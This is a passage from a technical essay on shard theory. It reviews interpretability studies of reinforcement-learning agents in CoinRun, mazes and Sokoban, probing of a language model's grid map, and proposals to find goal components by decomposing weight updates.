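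That claim is stronger than their evidence. Earlier layers could detect the coin and later ones discard the information before it reaches the second-to-last layer. Asking for help near ledges was also a good strategy, and a policy that has already found a good strategy may not learn to use a faint coin signal, even if one is present. A more direct test would be to train a probe on each layer to predict whether the picture contains a coin.

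Langosco and colleagues' results, however, suggest that the coin can have some influence on a CoinRun agent's moves. Their agents, which were different networks, missed the coin less often than the rate calculated for an agent that treats it as invisible. This was true even when the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. The safest conclusion is that the coin has little influence by the time the network chooses a move.

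The maze agent is different because the cheese's position varied during training, so tracking it helped the network get more reward. In CoinRun, running to the end of the level always led to the coin, so tracking the coin separately did not increase reward.

Hilton and colleagues propose a more general version of this idea, the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form where the training examples vary enough. They trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers rated how many features in each made sense. On average, the raters could interpret about 13% of the features in networks trained on 300 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the team calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". But it would explain why a network could have clear features for buzzsaws, which appear in many different places, and a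 poor one for the coin.

This is a problem for trying to find a trained agent's goals by listing the objects it detects. The coin was the only thing that ever earned this agent a reward, yet it may be among the objects that least affect its moves. A good test of the training-variety explanation would be to search for cheese-tracking channels in the maze network trained with the cheese always in the corner. If the explanation is right, those channels should be weaker or missing.

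### Intended moves in Sokoban

The clearest examples of parts that represent moves come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve, and planning ahead helps.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8×8 board with four boxes and four targets. Its network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which, unlike the maze network, carries memory from one move to the next. It has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move. It has no built-in simulator of the game or planning algorithm.

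The team guessed that a planning agent would need to represent, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". The team trained linear probes to predict these answers from the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the picture of the board. Adding the activations at neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to represent its plans for a square at that square's own position.

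The predictions formed routes when the team drew them on the board as arrows. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with another. The team also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each level. During the wait, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

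To test whether these representations affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues used the probes to edit them. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each answer $k$. Adding this vector to the activations $g_{x,y}$ at the square $(x,y)$ should make the network represent that answer there:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

They built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels, the routes were ways to walk to the boxes, and in another 200, they were ways to push a box to a target. On the short route they added the vector for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction that route took. The edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of about the same length.

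| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results for the agent's route had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Each average covers only five sets of vectors, so the rates for random vectors are rough estimates. The evidence that the first layer controls box routes is the weakest, but the third layer's results leave little doubt that the network acts on these representations.

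The edits changed how the agent reached its goal, but not the goal itself. An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level.

### Which channel stands for which push

Much of this is visible without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found channels in another DRC network that each represent moves in one direction, which they call path channels. A high activation at a square in a "push right" channel means that the network's plan includes pushing a box right from that square. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead.

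| Push | Number of channels | Example for the near future | Example for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | first layer, channel 13 | first layer, channel 24 |
| Down | 6 | second layer, channel 17 | first layer, channel 14 |
| Left | 5 | first layer, channel 31 | first layer, channel 23 |
| Right | 6 | second layer, channel 13 | third layer, channel 9 |

The channels for later moves are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over, and then moves it to a short-term one.

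Another 10 of the network's 96 channels represent the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. Eight mostly mark targets, and another eight pass the next move on to the output. The team found no clear meaning for the remaining 21.

By reading the weights between the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how the network builds a plan:

1. **Starting.** Filters that respond to boxes and targets activate the path channels on nearby squares.
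2. **Extending.** Other filters copy an activation to the next square along the route, working forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. **Pruning.** Obstacles produce negative activations. The same filters spread these back along the route, which cancels the steps that led to the obstacle and allows another route to grow.
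4. **Choosing.** If several directions are active on the same square, their short-term channels suppress one another until the strongest is left.

The team tested the last two steps by editing the network. In one level, they made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the planned route went through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, the same kind of edit protected the neighbouring step of the plan 85.1% of the time in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. For the choosing step, they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes then stayed active.

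To measure how much the agent depends on the path channels, they also erased what a set of channels had stored from earlier moves, but let the network recompute their activations from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the team also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which lowered it by 41.3%. The agent therefore relies heavily on a plan that it stores from move to move, mostly in these channels.

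In another test, the team tried to make the agent choose a different move in 10,000 situations. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, and editing the channels that pass on the next move worked at least 98.9% of the time. Editing the channels for the agent's own steps worked only 53.2% of the time, but those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included situations where it was pushing one.

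### A shared planner as a rival to shards

A "push right" channel meets much of the definition of a shard, but it applies to any box that needs to go right, whatever its target. Weakening the channel would make the agent worse at reaching many targets, so an experimenter could not use it to stop the agent from pursuing one target without affecting its pursuit of the others. The direction channels near the end of the maze network have the same limitation.

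The agent's single task is to get the boxes onto the targets, but its behaviour could also suggest several goals. It takes a box to one target in one level and to another target in the next, and it may change its plan when a route is blocked. An observer could describe this as a set of competing attractions, each triggered by its own situation. The network does contain a mechanism for competition, but the competition is between routes that all serve the same task. An agent can therefore make context-dependent choices, and have separate parts that researchers can edit, while pursuing only one goal.

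A planner can also create what looks like a preference. The Sokoban agent lost 0.1 reward for every step in training, and it usually takes the shorter of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the long route had three squares to go and the short one had two, it chose the short one. It normally chooses short routes because it finishes planning them first, and the path channels don't seem to represent length.

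The maze agent is less likely to fetch cheese that is a long walk away, and this could likewise be because it has trouble finding long routes. Its network can't build up a route over several moves, so it would have to do any route search in a single pass through its layers.

Results from Sokoban also weaken the argument that an agent influenced by irrelevant details is unlikely to have a single goal, because an imperfect planner can be sensitive to such details without having a second goal. Taufeeque and colleagues report that slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent one square can change which plan the network picks, for no reason they can identify.

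They also present the agent as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. If they are right, at least one small network fits the single-goal picture better than it fits shard theory. But Sokoban is a poor test of whether networks develop several goals. Every level poses the same task and the targets are interchangeable, so training did little to favor more than one goal.

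The planner would also be compatible with shards if several goals fed into it. Routes start at targets because certain filters activate the path channels there. Someone could train an agent with red and blue targets, each rewarded in different kinds of level, and check whether each colour has its own filters for starting routes. If removing the red filters stopped the agent from taking boxes to red targets but not to blue ones, the agent would have separable goals and a shared planner.

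Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and filters in four more networks trained from different random starting points. All had the same design, which suits this kind of planning because its memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent whose residual network is closer in design to the maze network. Nobody has yet described that agent's planning in the same detail.

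### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for maps and plans in a much larger network, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text grid showing its position, the walls and a goal square, and asked it to move one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes without loops. The model got its goal from the prompt, unlike the maze agent, which acquired its goals through rewards in mazes.

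To find out what the model represents, the team trained probes on its activations just before it began to reason in text. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was there. A small neural-network probe was right about 70% of the time, compared with only about 39% for linear probes. The model's map is therefore laid out less simply than the cheese channels or the path channels.

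The decoded map is also blurred. The probe nearly always marked the true goal square as the goal, but it marked several surrounding squares too, and it did the same for the agent's position. When the team took only the most likely square for each, that square was correct at least 80% of the time on the smallest grids and at most 40% of the time on the largest, according to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster. Even on the largest grids, it was less than two squares off on average.

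The team used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Over the same period, accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%. The team suggests that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the layout of the grid and towards the next move.

Longer plans were much harder to recover. The probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases before reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing each move at random. Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line, so repeating one direction would beat it without any information about the model's plan.

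The team compared each of the model's moves with the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. This is the most relevant result for shards, because it means an agent that heads for the wrong place may be pursuing the goal it was given, but with a faulty internal map.

Some of this agreement could be due to chance. In an open room, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a random error in the map will often make a wrong move look right. In a maze without loops, only one move is right at any square, and the decoded map accounted for only 37.4% of the mistakes there. Repeating the calculation with randomly placed errors would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

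The model's moves also matched the true grid slightly better than the decoded map, which would be odd if the model chose its moves using exactly that map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from picking one square for the goal and one for the agent, which discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the moves matched the decoded map better than the true grid. But more candidates also make it easier for any move to count as right.

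The same study also found behaviour that looks more like a second influence on the model's choices. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the team removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The team suspects the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

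An attraction triggered by seeing a key is close to what shard theory describes. But the prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have misunderstood the task. Or its internal map may be wrong, which the team's probes could test. If the decoded goal location moved towards the key just before a detour, the model would be confusing the key with the goal. If the location stayed the same, a separate attraction to the key would be more likely.

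Arghal and colleagues took activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place and copied them into the model's computation on the original grid. Doing this in a single layer, at the text positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's choice of moves changed only when the team replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is much like showing the model another grid, so the experiment doesn't yet show that the model uses the map that the probes decode to choose its moves.

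## Whether the components come from particular rewards

The last part of the definition of a shard is that it came from similar past rewards. Editing a finished network can't test this, but researchers can train networks on different rewards and compare them, or save the weight changes during training and sort them. Several teams have made such comparisons, but saving and sorting the changes is still mostly an idea.

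### What happens when the training changes

Langosco and colleagues found that, among the fifteen maze networks, those trained with larger cheese regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The regions ranged from 1×1 to 15×15 squares. According to Mini and colleagues, the 1×1 and 2×2 networks never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares, while the 5×5 network reached such cheese in 71.4% of the mazes with a decision square.

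The layout of the mazes helps explain why the 2×2 region produced so little cheese-seeking. The corner square is always open and the square diagonally next to it is always a wall, so the region has only two or three open squares. To reach the corner, the mouse has to cross an open square beside it. It therefore always finds the cheese if there are two open squares, and finds it two times out of three if there are three. When it misses the cheese, the cheese is one step past the corner. Detecting cheese would therefore hardly have increased this agent's reward. A 5×5 region can contain 17 open squares, and the path to the corner may cross as few as five of them, so an agent that ignored the cheese would often miss it.

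Cheese-seeking thus appeared once the rewards made it worthwhile, as shard theory would predict. The networks share a design and a training algorithm, so the position of the rewards is the likely cause. Random variation between training runs is a less likely cause, because Turner reported that Mini had trained further networks of the same design and found similar behaviour. The 5×5 network's success at finding cheese also fits its training. In a plot of 10,000 runs, it always found cheese inside its training region, and its success rate fell as the cheese got farther from the corner.

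The agents' attraction to the corner is harder to explain by past rewards. If it came from rewards concentrated in the top right, it should weaken as the region grows, but it shows no obvious sign of weakening. Turner observed that even the 15×15 agent sometimes goes to the corner, although its region covers the whole maze in seven of the twelve maze sizes. In the regressions on the other networks, the coefficient for the cheese's distance from the corner is also slightly larger in magnitude for the 15×15 network (-1.726) than for the 5×5 network in the same set of runs (-1.278). However, the sizes of these coefficients are unreliable, and a 15×15 region is still only 36% of the grid in the largest mazes.

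Enlarging the training region also gives the cheese more possible squares and puts some of them farther from the corner, so any effect could come from either change. One reader suggested keeping 25 possible squares but scattering them across the maze, and expected the agent to find the cheese nearly always. If it did, the pull toward the corner would depend on where the rewards were, not on how few squares they covered. Another test would be to move the training region to a different corner. If the pull moved with it, the network's design would be an unlikely cause.

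Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments complicates the claim that the components come from past rewards. The agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys at the top of the screen.

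The agent never earned a reward for picking up a key. Shard theory can explain its behaviour, because picking up a key always came before opening a chest, which was rewarded. But if a shard can come from anything that usefully precedes a reward, then requiring shards to come from particular rewards rules out very little. Langosco and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that keys gave the agent a more frequent signal than chests did.

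Changing how often collecting keys leads to reward could help separate these explanations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a version of the task with two main kinds of level, one with 3 keys and 10 chests and the other with 10 keys and 3 chests. Collecting every key wastes time mostly in levels with many keys. An experimenter could train agents on different mixtures of these levels and measure how far each agent detours to collect a useless key.

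### Whether training selects goals that maximize reward

Turner drew a broader conclusion from the 5×5 network. He wrote that people often describe training as selecting whatever earns the most reward, with the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to learn some things more easily than others) serving only to break ties. He argued against this view as follows:

1. In the 1×1 setting, going to the corner always earns the reward, so an agent that ignores the cheese is compatible with the view.
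2. In the 5×5 setting, going to the corner often misses the cheese, so "go to the corner" doesn't maximize reward.
3. If reward took priority over everything else, training in the 5×5 setting would have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese.
4. The actual agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

Turner concluded that the network had learned several goals, some of which wouldn't maximize reward on their own. In his view, this refutes the most confident claims that training selects reward-maximizing goals.

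A reader asked whether anyone holds the strong view that reward always comes first and inductive biases only break ties. If that were true, training would nearly always produce a network that had memorized the right moves for every training maze. The reader had never seen anyone predict this, and thought inductive biases clearly matter more than that.

The third step of Turner's argument is also doubtful. The 5×5 agent found the cheese in nearly every training episode, so its policy as a whole came close to maximizing reward. A policy of heading for the top right and taking any cheese nearby would earn about as much in training as a policy of going to the cheese, and it would produce a mixture of behaviour in new mazes. Someone who thinks training selects whole policies can therefore accept the result. The result is better evidence against the narrower claim that training gives a network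 one simple destination that maximizes reward.

The rule about heading for the top right describes the agent's behaviour. It doesn't show that different experiences shaped two separate parts of the network, although a shard theorist could count the rule's two parts as two shards.

### Whether a stronger algorithm would remove the mixture

The reader who thought the maze network too weak to be informative suggested repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, a stronger algorithm that trains a model of the environment as well as a critic and a network that chooses the moves. The reader predicted that DreamerV3 would learn the training mazes faster than PPO and then find the cheese in more than 69% of new mazes, roughly the original agent's rate. The reader gave even odds that the rate would exceed 90% and a 20% chance that it would exceed 99%.

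Turner agreed that DreamerV3 would learn faster, but expected its agent to miss the cheese in some new mazes. He would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. He also thought the cheese vector would probably work on the new network if it had the same design. He made these predictions assuming that DreamerV3 doesn't use its model to plan ahead when it acts. The reader replied that it runs no search when acting, although the network that chooses the moves does receive the model's internal state. Neither had run the experiment.

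A better algorithm wouldn't necessarily remove the mixture. The training mazes have cheese only in the top right, so even an agent that learns faster wouldn't see whether cheese elsewhere is worth fetching. DreamerV3 might still generalize better if its model learned that touching cheese brings reward regardless of its location.

If DreamerV3 produced the same mixture from the same mazes, the rewards would be more likely to be responsible. If its agent always went to the cheese, the same rewards would have produced different goals under different algorithms, so one couldn't infer a network's shards from its rewards alone.

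### Training on one goal and then another

One commenter on shard theory considers the path-dependence of reinforcement learning the most interesting question the theory raises. Training is path-dependent if the final behaviour depends on the order in which the agent encountered its rewards. Brown and Young tested this with the 108 agents whose choices between pairs of objects were very consistent.

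Brown and Young's mazes are 8×8 grids where each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each move that doesn't reach it, and an episode ends after at most 200 steps. They first trained 12 agents for 3 million steps each, one for every combination of three goal colours and four goal shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black goal, which gave them 96 agents trained in two stages.

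Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

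Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model that gives the agent a short list of numbers, $w$, from which one can work out how much it values each feature. Training on a goal changes $w$ until the goal's total value reaches a target, $1/\tau$:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

Here $\phi$ lists the goal's features, and $S$ is a table of how easily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. Suppose the network learns all features equally easily and confuses none of them, and the target is 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 1 more, split between red and cross.

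| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The order changes which shape the agent prefers, even though the rewards are the same. If the two goals shared no feature, the order wouldn't matter in this example. Brown and Young likewise found strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

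Brown and Young tested the model on 298 agents, including 190 trained with a second object in the maze that earned no reward. They measured its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities exactly match the observed ones. The table also shows how well each version predicted the two-stage agents when fitted only to the one-stage agents.

| Version of the model | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents |
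|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so early rewards have a lasting influence. Ignoring the order makes little difference, and Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation in preferences. They trained each agent from a single random starting point and used one algorithm and one network design.

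This is better evidence than the comparison of cheese regions that particular rewards shape preferences, because the experimenters chose which features would earn rewards and in what order. But they measured only behaviour, so a preference for diamonds might depend on a separate part of the network or on circuits that handle every object. The model also gives each feature one value that applies in every maze, so it fits an agent whose history shaped a single objective just as well as one with shards.

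Rewards aren't the only influence on these preferences either. In the fitted model, the learning strength is 8.9 for crosses and 1.6 for black, which is also the colour of the walls. Agents trained on black goals mostly learned to prefer the shape. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines preferred colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced that preference for colour in simpler 5×5 mazes. The studies used different objects and networks, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

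### Finding shards in the updates

Jacob Drori suggested a more direct approach in 2025. His post, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, starts from the clause in Pope and Turner's definition about "similar historical reinforcement events". He replaces reinforcement events with updates, the changes that the algorithm makes to the weights during training. His proposal has four steps:

1. Save the updates during training. Each update is a list with one number for every weight.
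2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these lists, to find directions of change that recur in many updates.
3. Count two updates as similar if they contain the same direction. One update can contain several directions, and so belong to several groups.
4. Call each recurring direction a shard.

The Heist thesis applied sparse autoencoders to activations. Here, the encoder turns an update $\Delta$ into a set of amounts $f_k$, most of which should be zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the update from those amounts, using one fixed direction $d_k$ for each:

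$$f_k=\max(0,\;e_k\cdot\Delta+b_k),\qquad \hat{\Delta}=\sum_k f_k\,d_k$$

Training adjusts the encoder's weights $e_k$ and $b_k$ and the directions $d_k$ together. In a common version, it minimizes

$$\lVert\Delta-\hat{\Delta}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the update, and the second penalizes using many directions at once.

For example, suppose a network has three weights and training produces the updates (3, 1, 0), (6, 2, 0), (0, 0, 5) and (3, 1, 5). All four can be rebuilt from two directions, (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 5). The first two updates use only the first direction, the third uses only the second, and the fourth uses both. Under Drori's definition, this network would have two shards.

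He names three practical obstacles:

- **Storage.** The autoencoder needs many updates, and each is as large as the network. For the maze network's 3.5 million weights, 10,000 updates would take up about 140 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Drori suggests studying only some of the weights, or training the autoencoder alongside the agent and keeping only the latest updates.
- **The size of the autoencoder.** The encoder and decoder each need a number for every weight in every direction. With 10,000 directions, an autoencoder for the maze network would have about 70 billion parameters. Low-rank methods, which build large tables of numbers from a few smaller ones, could reduce this.
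- **Sparsity.** It may be impossible to rebuild the updates accurately from a small number of directions, such as the hundred or so that sparse autoencoders often use at once.

Drori hopes that the third obstacle won't arise, because reinforcement learning seems to change relatively few weights in language models already trained on text. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such changes as sparse and scattered through the network. But those few weights could still change in many different ways rather than a few recurring ones. And the maze network started from random weights, so training may have had to change nearly all of them.

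In the same paper, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 30–60% between runs that used related datasets or different algorithms, compared with less than 15% expected by chance. This fits poorly with the idea that different rewards produce different components. The network's earlier training may strongly affect which weights change, though the overlap might be lower if the rewards were less closely related.

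Another difficulty is that large changes aren't always important. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with a method in which a language model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own output. The changes that affected reasoning were mainly in the middle layers, but reinforcement learning also made large changes to the top and bottom layers, where they had less effect. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct whole updates would use many of its directions to represent these less important changes.

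### Linking updates to situations

Drori also loses information by using updates in place of reinforcement events. A PPO update combines many moves, often from different episodes, so it may contain steps towards cheese, steps along corridors and corrections to the critic. Two updates could look alike because they came from the same period of training, even if different rewards produced them. Saving a separate gradient for each episode would help but would take more computation and storage.

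The cheese is the only source of reward in the maze. Every rewarded episode ends there, including those that taught the mouse to head for the top right. If separate cheese and corner shards exist, they can't come from different kinds of reward. They would have to come from different moves before the same reward, such as early moves up and right for the corner shard and the last few steps for the cheese shard. To test this, a researcher would need the gradient for each move and the positions of the mouse and the cheese.

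To count as a shard in Pope and Turner's sense, a recurring direction would also have to affect the agent's decisions. The natural test is to subtract some of the direction from the finished network's weights. If the mouse then stopped fetching cheese but still went to the corner as reliably as before, the direction would link a separable influence on its decisions to the moves that produced that influence. The test might fail even if the theory is right, because later training can reorganize the changes made by an early update.

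### What parameter decomposition can do

To identify the computations themselves, Drori refers to parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a trained network's weights into simpler parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used the most advanced version as of May 2026 to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Earlier methods had worked mainly on toy models, though one study had applied a predecessor to a single layer of the language model GPT-2 small.

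The method writes each table of weights $W$ approximately as a sum of very simple tables, called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

When activations $x$ reach a subcomponent, it outputs $u_c(v_c\cdot x)$. It adds the pattern $u_c$ in proportion to how much of the pattern $v_c$ is present in $x$, and contributes nothing if $v_c$ is absent. This resembles the requirement in the shard definition that a computation activate only in certain situations.

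Many different sets of subcomponents could sum to the same weights, so Bushnaq and colleagues add further requirements. The network should need as few subcomponents as possible on any one input, and removing any combination of the others should leave its output unchanged. The training procedure enforces this by searching for the combinations whose removal would change the output most. This test is much stricter than those in the maze experiments, where researchers removed one channel or a few chosen by hand.

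The resulting subcomponents were mostly interpretable, and some spanned several attention heads, the units that move information between words. Bushnaq and colleagues also used them to rewrite the part of the model that predicts emoticons, which shows that at least one targeted change to the weights is possible. But predicting an emoticon is very different from pursuing a goal, and the model was trained to predict text, without any rewards.

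There seems to be no published attempt to apply parameter decomposition to the updates of a network trained by reinforcement learning, or to carry out Drori's proposal. The two would have to work together, because decomposing a finished network identifies its parts but not their history. For each part, a researcher could measure how far every saved gradient pushed the weights towards it:

$$h_c(t)=\Delta_t\cdot\theta_c$$

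Here $\Delta_t$ is the change that the gradient from move $t$ would make, and $\theta_c$ is the part written as a list of weights. In the maze network, a part that responds to cheese should have grown mostly through moves near cheese. If it grew just as much through moves far from any cheese, it would not satisfy the clause about similar past rewards, even if it tracked the cheese well in the finished network. Gradient routing makes this reconstruction unnecessary, because the experimenter decides in advance which weights can learn from which episodes.
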